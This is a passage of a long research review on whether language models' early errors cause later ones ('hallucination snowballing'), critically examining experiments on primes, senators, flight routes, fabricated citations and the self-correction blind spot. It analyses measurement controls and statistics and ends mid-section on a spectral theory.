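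Zhang and colleagues call the likely cause exposure bias. During training, a model learns to continue text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, which may contain errors. They add that published text rarely includes abandoned drafts, so a model sees few examples of someone noticing a mistake and going back. Both points are versions of autoregressive commitment. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers a simpler account, in which repeated wrong answers in the context strengthen the model's association with the false output. Such an association could produce a false factorisation even if the model had no tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answer.

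The researchers couldn't inspect the probabilities of ChatGPT or GPT-4, so they tested the hypothesis only indirectly. Sampling at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 instead of 0 changed GPT-4's average error rate by less than two percentage points. They also tried beam search on Llama-2, keeping ten partial responses in parallel. Wrong answers fell from 49.6% to 35.2% on primes but rose from 53.0% to 73.0% on senators, and the average over the three sets did not change. This is weak evidence against commitment, because beam search favours the most probable response, and a fluent false explanation can be more probable than a true one.

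A model's explanation does not always agree with the wrong answer before it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models, partly on Zhang and colleagues' primes, and told the models to think step by step. The March version of GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and then reason anyway. For 17077, it wrote "No" but then concluded, correctly, that the number is prime. Chen and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and the instruction to reason may have made such reversals more likely than in Zhang and colleagues' test.

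### How much can a model compute in one step?

The argument about sequential steps relies on a theoretical result that William Merrill, one of the paper's authors, published with Ashish Sabharwal in 2023. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can do many calculations at once but must finish before the next begins. The longest chain of dependent calculations behind each token is therefore fixed, however hard the question is. Finding a long route through a large map seems to require following connections one by one, and a large enough map would need a longer chain than the layers provide.

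Merrill and Sabharwal made this precise using TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if the number of components grows no faster than some power of the input's length. They proved that a transformer with limited numerical precision can't solve any problem outside TC⁰ in one generation step. Zhang and colleagues can apply this theorem only if primality and graph connectivity (the flight problem) lie outside TC⁰, which nobody has proved.

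The assumption that connectivity is outside TC⁰ is standard. The researchers describe connectivity as complete for L, the class of problems solvable with very little working memory. If TC⁰ contained connectivity, it would contain every problem in L, which most theorists doubt. The case for primality is weaker. Since every problem in TC⁰ is also in L, showing that primality is outside L would put it outside TC⁰ too, but whether primality is in L is an open question. Neither argument covers the senator questions, which require a search through facts the model has memorised.

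The theorem also concerns problems of unlimited size, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that it holds only above a certain level of difficulty, but their test questions are small. Dividing a number below 20,000 by the 34 primes up to 139 is enough to show whether it is prime, and a network could in principle do all 34 divisions in parallel. On the flight map, no real route has more than two flights, so a network only needs to check for a direct flight or for one city that connects the origin and destination. A circuit of fixed depth can do that on a map of any size.

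The theory therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 had to guess on these questions. It may never have learned a fast method, which would also leave it guessing. However, random guessing would get half the answers right, and GPT-4 got only 16.6%. It must have favoured the wrong answer on all three sets, "No" for primes and "Yes" for senators and flights.

### Questions with only one right answer

Because every question in a set has the same answer, an error rate mostly measures which answer the model tends to give. Chen and colleagues showed this for primality by adding 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 called 499 of the composites composite, but it also called 488 of the primes composite. It could barely tell the two apart, yet it would have scored 99.8% on a test of only composites and 2.4% on a test of only primes.

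An early version of that paper used only the primes, and many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputed this with a test on 500 composites, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. All four versions were about equally bad. In the March responses, GPT-4 often listed the possible factors and then declared that none divided the number, without doing the divisions.

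The March version of GPT-4 did better on Chen and colleagues' own composites, with 84.0% of all its answers correct. Their set included numbers such as 16450 and 9175, which are easily recognised as composite from the last digit. Which answer the model favours also depends on the prompt. In both follow-up tests, the March version usually called primes prime when told to reason step by step. When Zhang and colleagues asked it directly in April and May 2023, it called three quarters of them composite.

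The same problem affects the largest rerun of the questions. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on all three sets, with prompts such as "First, respond with yes or no. If no, then provide its factorization." GPT-4 answered 86% of the questions wrongly, and Llama-3-70B was wrong on 87% of those it answered. RedPajama 3B, the smallest model tested, had the lowest error rate, at 39%. It is unlikely to be better than GPT-4 at finding primes, senators and flight routes, so its score probably reflects a different tendency to say yes or no. The researchers did not test whether the models could recognise their own false claims.

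*SCE* (2025) reuses the prime and senator questions to test hallucination detectors. The false answer is always "No" for primes and "Yes" for senators, so a detector could get a perfect score by learning those two rules.

### Does a "no" show recognition?

A similar objection applies to the second stage, where the correct answer is always no. A prime has no factors to find, an invented flight is never on the list, and the senator either went to a different college or represented a different state. A model that always answered no would therefore appear to recognise all its mistakes. Neither version of the paper includes a control that measures how often the models reject true claims.

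With such a control, a researcher could calculate how well a model discriminates between the two:

discrimination = share of false claims rejected − share of true claims rejected

Zhang and colleagues' test measures only how often a model rejects its false claims, so two models can score the same even if one of them also rejects most true claims. In an invented example, both models reject 92% of their false claims and score 92%. One rejects 8% of true claims, so its discrimination (the difference between the two rates) is 84 percentage points. The other rejects 90% of true claims, so its discrimination is 2 points.

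The models are unlikely to have a general bias toward answering "no", given the published results. GPT-4 said yes to 88.4% of the original flight questions and 87.0% of the senator questions, and ChatGPT accepted most of its own false factors. In the senator check, the researchers also asked whether the person had represented the state, which is sometimes true. GPT-4 had claimed that John P. Hale was a senator for New Hampshire who had attended the University of Pennsylvania. In the new session, it correctly said that he had represented New Hampshire but had not attended that university. The paper doesn't report how often the models correctly confirmed such true claims.

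A tendency to answer "no" to questions about numbers is harder to rule out. GPT-4 answered no when asked whether 9791 was prime, and offered the factors 13 × 751, whose product is actually 9763. In new sessions, the researchers asked whether 9791 was divisible by 13 and then by 751, and GPT-4 again said no to both. A model could give all three answers without doing any arithmetic. Between 2023 and March 2024, the rate at which GPT-3.5 rejected its own false factors rose from 36.9% to 99.4%, but the share of primes it called composite also rose, from 67.8% to 94.6%. A stronger tendency to answer "no" would explain both changes, whereas better division could explain only the first.

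Another weakness of the senator check is that a model could often pass it by guessing. GPT-4 confirmed one of the two claims about Hale and denied the other, and the researchers counted this as successful detection. If one denial is enough, a model that tossed a coin for each claim would pass 75% of the time, and GPT-4's rate for senators was 74.3%. GPT-4 was probably not guessing, since both its answers about Hale were correct, but guessing cannot be ruled out from the rate alone.

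The flight questions give the best evidence that GPT-4 could recognise its errors. It had the full list of flights in both sessions, so it did not need to remember a fact or do any arithmetic. On the original questions, it leaned toward "Yes". A control would also have been simple, because most of the flights in its false routes could be real, as in the route from F to I. If GPT-4 had confirmed the real flight from F to H and denied the false one from K to G, a general tendency to say yes or no could not explain the result.

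The second stage tests only the supporting claims, so even perfect discrimination would not show that a model can recognise its original answer as false. GPT-4 could reject both 13 and 751 as factors of 9791 and still treat 9791 as composite. Rejecting one senator or one flight likewise does not rule out another senator or another route. If the researchers had repeated the original question in a new session at temperature 0, GPT-4 would probably have given the same wrong answer. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that these models defended wrong answers with claims they would often reject when asked about them separately.

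Ravichander and colleagues looked up the senators' real colleges in C4, a large web corpus that they used as a stand-in for the Llama models' training data. The correct college was often there even when the model named a wrong one, so missing training data is not the obvious explanation for these errors. A gap in knowledge may still be part of the cause, because a model may not have learned a fact well enough to recall it even if the fact appears in the corpus.

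The two stages also differ in difficulty, because checking whether 13 divides 9791 is easier than finding a factor. A model might therefore produce bad factors and later reject them even if its first answer had no influence on it. Measuring that influence requires changing the first error and letting the model continue, as Sadi and colleagues did in a separate 2026 experiment.

### When a reasoning trace comes first

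The most recent published repetition of the second stage appears to be the researchers' own rerun in March 2024. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses the term "snowball" for Qwen3 models, but measures whether unsupported claims occur close together. A claim was more likely to be unsupported when the previous claim was also unsupported, by a factor that rose with model size from 1.28 to 2.85. When the analysis was restricted to responses with both supported and unsupported claims, which partly controls for difficult topics, the factor rose from 1.08 to 1.71. The study does not test whether the models would reject the claims in a new session.

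Later models probably make fewer of the initial mistakes. In *GraphOmni* (2025), GPT-4o answered 91% to 96% of connectivity questions correctly, depending on their difficulty, and the reasoning model o4-mini answered 92% to 99% correctly. Random answers scored about two thirds. The graphs and prompts differ from those in the flight questions, so these figures can't show how much models have improved on the original test.

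A reasoning trace removes both conditions that Zhang and colleagues described. The model no longer has to answer first, and it can spread a long calculation over many tokens, each with its own pass through the layers. Even in 2023, asking GPT-4 and ChatGPT to think step by step eliminated most of their wrong answers. But if a product hides the trace, a response that opens with "No" may look like an early guess even though the model has already reasoned at length.

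False claims in a reasoning trace may also lead to a wrong answer, rather than defend one already given. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) tested models on graph colouring, in which linked points must receive different colours. Models sometimes invented links and then claimed that the graph was impossible to colour. For DeepSeek-R1 on one version of the task, 33 of 39 such wrong answers would have been correct if the invented links had existed. For Grok 3 Mini at low reasoning effort, the figure was only 17 of 143. DeepSeek-R1's invented links may therefore have caused its wrong answers, whereas GPT-4's false factors came after its wrong answer and supported it.

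A model can also commit to something early in the trace. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) describes a model that kept repeating the same false sentence until it failed to give a valid answer. By contrast, another model settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of a band in its trace but named Fred Hager in its final answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews conflicting evidence on whether models correct themselves, including a study that found that reflection in the trace mostly confirms the model's existing answer and rarely changes it. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) notes that a longer trace gives a model more chances to make errors and to correct them, so a fair test has to count both.

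Repeating the two-stage test on a reasoning model would require another control. If the model can reason for a thousand tokens in the new session, it can do the division and reject a false factor that it originally wrote down without checking. The rejection would show what the model can work out with extra reasoning, not necessarily what it could recognise when it made the claim. Giving the model the same reasoning budget in both sessions would reduce this problem, as would allowing no reasoning in the second.

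## Does one early error cause the later ones?

False claims in a long response tend to come in groups, as *Reliability Scales Inversely* found for Qwen3 models. But errors can cluster without causing each other, because a hard topic makes every claim about it more likely to be false.

Suppose half of a model's responses are about easy topics, where each claim has a 10% chance of being false, and half are about hard topics, where the chance is 70%. Within each response, the claims are independent, so no error causes another. Yet across all the responses, a claim is false 62.5% of the time after a false claim and only 25% of the time after a true one, a ratio of 2.5. This happens because a false claim is more likely to come from a response about a hard topic, where the next claim is also more likely to be false.

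The preprint controls for difficulty by keeping only responses with both supported and unsupported claims, but this removes only part of the effect. If every response in the invented example has eight claims, the control lowers the ratio from 2.5 to about 1.5. The ratio stays above 1 because the remaining responses still cover both easy and hard topics. The preprint's highest ratio after this control was 1.71, so differences in difficulty could account for much or all of the clustering. Difficulty can also vary within a response, for example when a biography makes several claims in a row about an obscure period of someone's life.

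To measure causation, a researcher has to change the first claim and leave the question alone:

effect = P(later error | first claim made false) − P(later error | first claim made true)

The topic is the same in both terms, so its difficulty cancels out.

### Do larger models snowball faster?

In a single-author preprint, Kushal Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable because their mistakes snowball faster. He tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families with reasoning turned off. Claude, with access to web search, split the responses into claims and checked each one, and no human reviewed its labels.

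The table shows how often a claim was unsupported in responses that contained both kinds of claim. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | After a supported claim | After an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

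The ratio rises with every step in size, but the difference hardly changes after 1.7 billion parameters. The ratio keeps rising because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim, which makes the denominator smaller. For the smallest model, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.35 even if every claim after an unsupported one had also been unsupported. The rate of a second error after a first also fell with model size, from 80% to 50%.

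The trend is less regular under greedy decoding. On a subset of 32 prompts, the ratio rose from 1.43 in the smallest model to 2.14 in Qwen3-4B, fell to 1.66 in Qwen3-8B, then rose to 1.79 in Qwen3-14B.

Chakrabarti also reports how the rate of unsupported claims changes over the course of a response. On prompts from FActScore, a benchmark that asks for short biographies, Qwen3-32B's rate started at 13.8% and rose by 229.6%, to about 45%. Qwen3-0.6B's rate started at 97.0% and rose by only 1.6%. The larger model's rate rose far more, but the smaller model's could have risen by at most 3.1% before reaching 100%.

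The preprint also fits a straight line to the same biographies, which gives somewhat different starting rates. The table shows the results, with final rates calculated from the starting rates and slopes.

| Model | Unsupported at the start | Unsupported at the end | Rise (percentage points) | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 90.4% | 93.1% | 2.7 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.5% | 89.6% | 7.1 | 8.6% |
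| Qwen3-4B | 56.6% | 80.9% | 24.3 | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6% | 58.3% | 17.7 | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.7% | 36.9% | 15.2 | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.3% | 42.6% | 22.3 | 110.1% |

Among models with at least 4 billion parameters, the percentage-point rise in error rate from the beginning to the end of a biography shows no trend with model size. The relative rise more than doubles as models get larger, because their starting error rate falls. Qwen3-32B's error rate at the end of a biography is about the same as Qwen3-8B's at the beginning.

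In log-odds, a fairer scale, the decline across a biography was 1.78 for Qwen3-4B and 1.65 for Qwen3-32B. On LongFact++, a set of open-ended questions about 401 topics, it was 0.40 for the smallest Qwen3 model, 1.00 for Qwen3-4B and 1.14 for Qwen3-32B. Of the two OLMo models, the larger declined less on biographies but more on LongFact++. There is some evidence that very small models decline less, but little evidence that the decline keeps growing with model size.

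Even a real decline in accuracy across a response could have a cause other than snowballing. Biographies often open with the best-known facts about a person and move on to details that are harder to recall, so a model would make more errors toward the end even if its earlier errors had no effect.

### What exposure bias predicts

Exposure bias, the gap between the text a model sees in training and the text it continues in use, is a reason to expect that errors do affect later claims. During pretraining, the model learns to minimise

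−[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of a reference text. If the model would have chosen the wrong first token, training still supplies the right one before asking for the second. In use, nothing replaces the wrong token, so the model has to continue from a mistake that it never had to deal with in pretraining. Later training can narrow the gap, since reinforcement learning scores text that the model itself has generated.

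Self-conditioning is a change in a model's error rate caused by its own earlier errors in the context. The size of this effect has to be measured by experiment, because a model may also recover from its errors. Sadi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which He and colleagues found that language models partly recovered from errors inserted into their text.

Exposure bias by itself predicts that later claims will be less accurate, but not that they will support the first error. Self-conditioning could also occur without any gap between training and use. Published text that contains one false claim probably contains more false claims than average, so a model that predicts such text well should assign a higher probability to further errors after the first.

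### Replacing the first wrong fact

Sadi and colleagues edited the first error. They used 200 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short, often obscure factual questions. Three instruction-tuned models answered them at temperature 0: GPT-OSS-120B, ALLaM-2-7B and Qwen3.6-27B, which writes a reasoning trace first. In 128 of the 600 responses, the model stated a wrong fact and then added at least one claim that built on it. The researchers removed 17 of these because the model had hedged or refused, leaving 111.

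One question was who developed Japan's first arc lamp. GPT-OSS-120B named the wrong engineer, then added an employer and a city where he had demonstrated the lamp. The researchers cut the response off after the name, replaced the name with the correct one, Ichisuke Fujioka, and let the model continue. In another version they used "Shoichi Tanaka", which was plausible but also wrong. Two annotators, who did not know which version they were reading, checked the claims after the name.

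The share of responses containing a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1% when the correct fact was in place. This comparison covers 106 responses, because the model refused to continue in the other five. The average number of later errors fell from 1.70 to 0.75 per response. The median continuation was 29 words long in the originals and 28 after the correction, so the drop does not simply reflect shorter continuations.

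Later errors were about as common after the other wrong fact as after the correct one. Among the 97 responses in which the model accepted both replacements, 45.4% contained a later error after the correct fact and 39.2% after the wrong one. Chance could easily produce this 6-percentage-point difference. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published counts, runs from 18 points lower after the wrong fact to 5 points higher. On these questions, whether the first claim was true made no detectable difference to later errors, and a false first claim is unlikely to have made them much more common.

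The reasoning model, Qwen3.6-27B, may be an exception. Its responses contained an error in 3 of 14 cases after the correct fact and 7 of 14 after the wrong one, but this is too few responses to establish a difference. ALLaM-2-7B supplied 72 of the 111 responses, so the overall result mostly reflects one small model.

Sadi and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell from 92.5% because the original fact supported a chain of details, which any replacement would break, whether true or false. A model that names an engineer may associate him with an employer and a city, but it has fewer associations with an unfamiliar name. If so, the content of the first error does shape the later ones, even though replacing it with a different false name would be no worse than replacing it with a true one.

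They also suggest that some of the later errors were unrelated to the first fact, and that the new continuation happened to contain fewer of them. The way the responses were selected makes this more likely. All the originals had further claims built on the wrong fact, and nearly all had later errors, so even a new continuation of the same text might have contained fewer errors. To measure this, the researchers could have kept the original wrong name and sampled a new continuation at a higher temperature. Without that control, the 44-point drop cannot be attributed entirely to the change of fact.

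### Did the models know better?

If a model's earlier words cause its later errors, it should do better without them. Sadi and colleagues tested this by asking each question again in a separate session and requesting the correct answer in one clear sentence. The models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly. So in nearly every case, the first error was not what kept the model from readily giving a correct answer.

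This result does not necessarily contradict the 2023 finding that GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims, because the two experiments asked about different parts of the response. Sadi and colleagues asked for the original answer again, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked about the claims made to support it. The equivalent test for the arc lamp would be to ask GPT-OSS-120B whether the engineer it named had worked for that employer. Sadi and colleagues did not ask about such later claims, so the models might have rejected some of them.

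The choice of questions also matters. GPT-4's invented flights and factors were easy to check, but a model that never learned the answer to a question about an early Japanese engineer has no similar way to check its response. Sadi and colleagues first wrote their own questions, but these produced at most one usable error, so they switched to SimpleQA. They selected questions that the models got wrong, which also made the models likely to fail again when asked almost the same thing.

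The claim that models stick to an error despite having the correct information therefore has no support on obscure factual questions, at least for the first error. It could still hold where a model can easily check its later claims. Sadi and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with questions that each model answers correctly on its own. A researcher would then have to plant the first error and see whether the model still defended it.

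### Changing the token probabilities

Chakrabarti tried to reduce later errors without editing any claims. His method runs a larger model from the same family alongside the one being tested, such as Qwen3-32B alongside Qwen3-8B. For each possible next token x, it calculates how far the two models disagree:

δ(x) = log p(x) − log o(x)

p(x) is the smaller model's probability for the token and o(x) is the larger model's. If the smaller model gives a name a probability of 20% and the larger one gives it 0.2%, δ is ln(100), or about 4.6.

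When the larger model strongly favours a token that the smaller one underrates, the method replaces p(x) for a stretch of two tokens with new probabilities proportional to

p(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

where μ is the average of δ. The squared term lowers the probability of tokens whose disagreement is far from average, and λ sets how strongly. The value of ν keeps the average at μ, which is meant to stop the larger model from simply supplying its own answer.

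In six models, this reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74%. The smallest reduction was in OLMo-3-7B, from 60.6% to 39.4%, and the largest was in Llama-3.2-3B, from 45.7% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from the best of the tested settings, which Chakrabarti chose after seeing the results. The Qwen3 and OLMo models did not improve when he tried to spread the disagreements out instead of narrowing them, so not every disturbance helps. He describes the reductions as an upper limit because the method needs the larger model at every step.

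The experiment shows that information from a larger model can prevent errors, but it does not show that the first error caused the later ones. The method intervened wherever the two models diverged, on 16 to 48 tokens per response, so it could prevent a later error directly. The experiment never corrected the first error alone while keeping the rest of the process the same.

A narrower version comes closer to testing whether one claim influences another. It changes the probabilities only for the words between two consecutive unsupported claims. Across seven models, the second claim was no longer unsupported in 21% to 60% of cases.

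This version has the same selection problem as the repaired SimpleQA answers. Every original response had an unsupported second claim, so any change that produced a new claim would sometimes improve it. In the preprint's Qwen3 responses with both supported and unsupported claims, the claim after an unsupported one was supported 32% of the time for the 1.7B model, 40% for the 4B model and 50% for the 8B model. The intervention prevented 21–28%, 50–52% and 33–39% of second errors in these models, depending on the setting. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but randomly resampling the second claim might have prevented about as many errors.

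### Errors in a long sequence

When the parts of an answer don't depend on each other, an early error should not lead to later ones. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested models on such a task in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. The model receives a long string of DNA letters and replaces each one with its partner, A with T and C with G. The prompt contains everything needed, yet the models averaged only 37.8% precision, the share of letters they wrote that were correct.

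The study tested more than 50 models on six main tasks, including matrix multiplication and predicting the output of computer code. Earlier answers were more accurate. When 15% of the previous items were wrong, the next item was correct only about half the time.

This relation is ambiguous in the same way as the clustering of false claims, and the scoring may exaggerate it. The main analysis compares the two sequences position by position, so a model that skips one letter but otherwise applies the rule perfectly will have most of its later letters marked wrong. The researchers also tried a more flexible alignment, which changed the results on some tasks.

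They therefore ran a controlled test on the DNA task. They took a model's partial answer, changed some correct letters to incorrect ones or the reverse, and had the model produce a later letter again, keeping the source string and the letter's position the same. Adding errors made that letter less likely to be correct and fixing errors made it more likely, but adding errors had the larger effect.

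The share of errors in the whole answer so far had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters, with each adjusted for the other. Accuracy also fell as answers grew longer with the share of errors held constant, but 95% of this decline occurred within about the first 67 letters. The evidence for an effect of length is weaker because Amit and colleagues did not edit length directly.

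This is better evidence of self-conditioning than the SimpleQA experiment provides, because making earlier output false increased later errors on a task the model had the information to do. But it does not show that the models made later errors to stay consistent with earlier ones. If an answer repeatedly pairs A with G, a model may treat those pairs as examples of the rule and imitate them. Incorrect letters could also make it harder for the model to track its position in the source string. Neither mechanism would explain why GPT-4 offered false factors to support a verdict.

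### Later turns of a conversation

An error can also carry over into later answers in the same conversation, because earlier answers remain in the context. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) studied three-turn conversations that each began with a question about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines or programming. Another language model read the conversation and wrote the follow-up questions. On the first three subjects, the tested models had to cite sources, and an automated judge checked whether each source existed and supported the claim.

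Error rates rose from turn to turn on these three subjects but fell in programming. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to the questions, which started broad and narrowed to specific functions or bugs. The questions could also explain the rise in the other subjects, if follow-ups asked for details that are harder to get right. They may also have carried errors forward, since the model that wrote them had the earlier false claims in its input.

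Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to self-conditioning, which Sinha and colleagues described in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). As evidence, Fan and colleagues report that models repeated some of the incorrect references from their first answer. For questions about research papers, the table shows how often this happened and the overall share of claims that were false or unsupported.

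| Model | Incorrect references in first answer | Repeated later | Share repeated | False or unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% | 88.6% |

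Most incorrect references did not reappear, so repetition alone is unlikely to account for the high error rates in later turns. Even a repeated reference may not come from the earlier answer, because a model that associates a topic with a nonexistent paper might also cite it in a new conversation. A better test would replace the false references in the first answer with real ones, keep the same follow-up question and compare the error rates.

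The table also shows no consistent effect of reasoning on whether a model repeats its earlier errors. With reasoning, GPT-5 repeated a larger share of its incorrect references, while GPT-5.2 repeated a smaller share. Reasoning reduced the overall error rate across the four subjects from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did slightly worse than its standard one. More reasoning did not always lower the error rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Fan and colleagues note that models tend to write longer answers with more claims at higher effort, which gives them more opportunities for error.

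Reasoning may also make the remaining errors harder to find. Amit and colleagues found that, on average, precision was 78.2% higher with reasoning, but AUROC was 23.3% lower. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher confidence score to a randomly chosen correct item than to a randomly chosen incorrect one. The reasoning models made fewer initial errors that could affect later items, but their confidence scores were less useful for identifying which items were wrong. These results cover only the final answers, so they do not show whether errors inside a reasoning trace lead to more errors there.

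## Does it matter that the error is the model's own?

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 about its false factors in a new session, which moved the factors from the model's response to a user's question. A researcher can test whether this move matters by putting the same error in each place and comparing how often the model still reaches the right answer.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran this comparison on 14 open models without reasoning. In the internal condition, the user asks "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" The experimenter starts the model's response with "The answer is 3." and lets the model continue. In the external condition, the user's message contains the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a fresh response. In the published example, the model ends its turn without correcting the error in the internal condition, but explains that the answer is 2 in the external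 one.

Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the correct final answer despite the error. On the easiest questions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 99.7% when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in the model's own response. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, is 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%. A value of 0 means the error's location made no difference, and a negative value means the model did better with errors in its own response.

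Because the measure is a ratio, it can be large even when the gap in accuracy is small. On the hardest questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 18.1% to 2.0%, a blind spot of 89% from a gap of 16 points. Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 57.6% to 14.1%, a lower blind spot of 76% despite a gap of more than 43 points.

The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5 contains trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. For GSM8K-SC, GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning error into solutions to school mathematics problems. PRM800K-SC uses mathematical solutions in which a language model had made a genuine mistake. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models, including in a condition where Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's response.

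| Dataset | Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's response | Error in model's response, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the two closed models that Tsui tested. Most closed models don't let a user write the start of their response, so the test is hard to repeat on them. The open models also differed widely on SCLI5, where Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own response and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning turned off, corrected 0.4%.

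### What else differs between the two conditions?

A transformer keeps no separate record of who produced a token. If an experimenter inserts "The answer is 3." into a response, the model computes the same activations as if it had generated those words itself. An experiment can therefore manipulate authorship only by changing cues in the context, such as the marker that opens the model's turn.

Moving the error into a user's message changes more than this cue. A question followed by a wrong answer looks like a request to check the answer, and the model has to reply. In the internal condition, "The answer is 3." is already a complete response, so the model will most likely stop there. It can fail the test this way without assessing the answer. Tsui notes that the design can't vary the speaker's role and the position of the text separately, and limits the claim to "conversational role rather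 than authorship".

Inserted errors also differ from the mistakes that models make by themselves. A model that would never write that 1 + 1 is 3 easily recognises the error when a user makes it, but a model's natural errors tend to occur where its knowledge is weak. Tsui took mistakes that small Llama and Qwen models had made and put them in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

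Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had enough knowledge to catch. The figures could also be too high, because every original answer was wrong and a fresh attempt at the question would sometimes succeed by luck. Asking the question again without showing the error would measure how often that happens. Either way, the blind spot on inserted errors is a poor guide to how many of its ordinary mistakes a model could correct. Sadi and colleagues' results on obscure questions also suggest this.

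### What does "Wait" do?

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without further training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on the longer problems, where they raised accuracy on GSM8K-SC to about 61% and 60%, respectively. Across the three datasets, "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost matching the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 90.8%.

"Wait" keeps the model from ending its response, but it also suggests that something is wrong. Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so a model that changed its answer whenever it saw "Wait" would do well. In 142 of the 286 SCLI5 questions, the model has to pick the larger or smaller of two numbers, so switching to the other number is always correct. Adding "Wait" after correct answers would show how many the models abandon.

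Blind switching can't explain the result on GSM8K-SC, where a model has to find a specific number. Accuracy there rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, so the models could do the calculation, and the word got them to continue and do it.

### Training on corrections

Tsui's explanation is that the data used to turn a base model into an assistant rarely shows writers correcting themselves. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several training collections. In five standard instruction datasets, the median example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Some of this difference arises because reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, but the contrast is still large. Tsui's explanation resembles exposure bias but concerns later training, in which human examples and preferences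 favour polished answers.

To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces. Its accuracy on errors in its own response rose from 13.6% to 61.9% on SCLI5 and from 1.9% to 36.3% on GSM8K-SC, and its blind spot fell by 76% across the three datasets. Most of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of checking rather than new mathematical facts. This shows that such data can reduce the blind spot, but it is weaker evidence that a lack of such data caused it, because the model also learns from the traces to write at length instead of stopping after an answer.

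Tsui also changed the model's activations directly. Averaging the difference between the two conditions' activations at the last token of each error gave a direction that separates the model's own turn from the user's. Subtracting a multiple of that direction in layer 13 should make an error in the model's response look more like one in a user's message. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random direction of the same size left it at 1.9%. Accuracy was 65.2% when the error was in a real user message, so the change closed less than half of the gap.

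With a stronger change, Llama occasionally opened a new turn before correcting the error, as it would when replying to a user. The direction may therefore represent whose turn it is, which would explain its effect without assuming that the model is attached to its earlier claims. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work mostly in another way.

### A spectral theory of the blind spot

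In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a mathematical cause instead. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or shrinks from token to token. A matrix describes how the disturbance changes at each step, and the product of these matrices describes how it changes over the whole response. The product's spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If the product is applied repeatedly, disturbances die out when ρ is below 1, and some grow when ρ is above 1.

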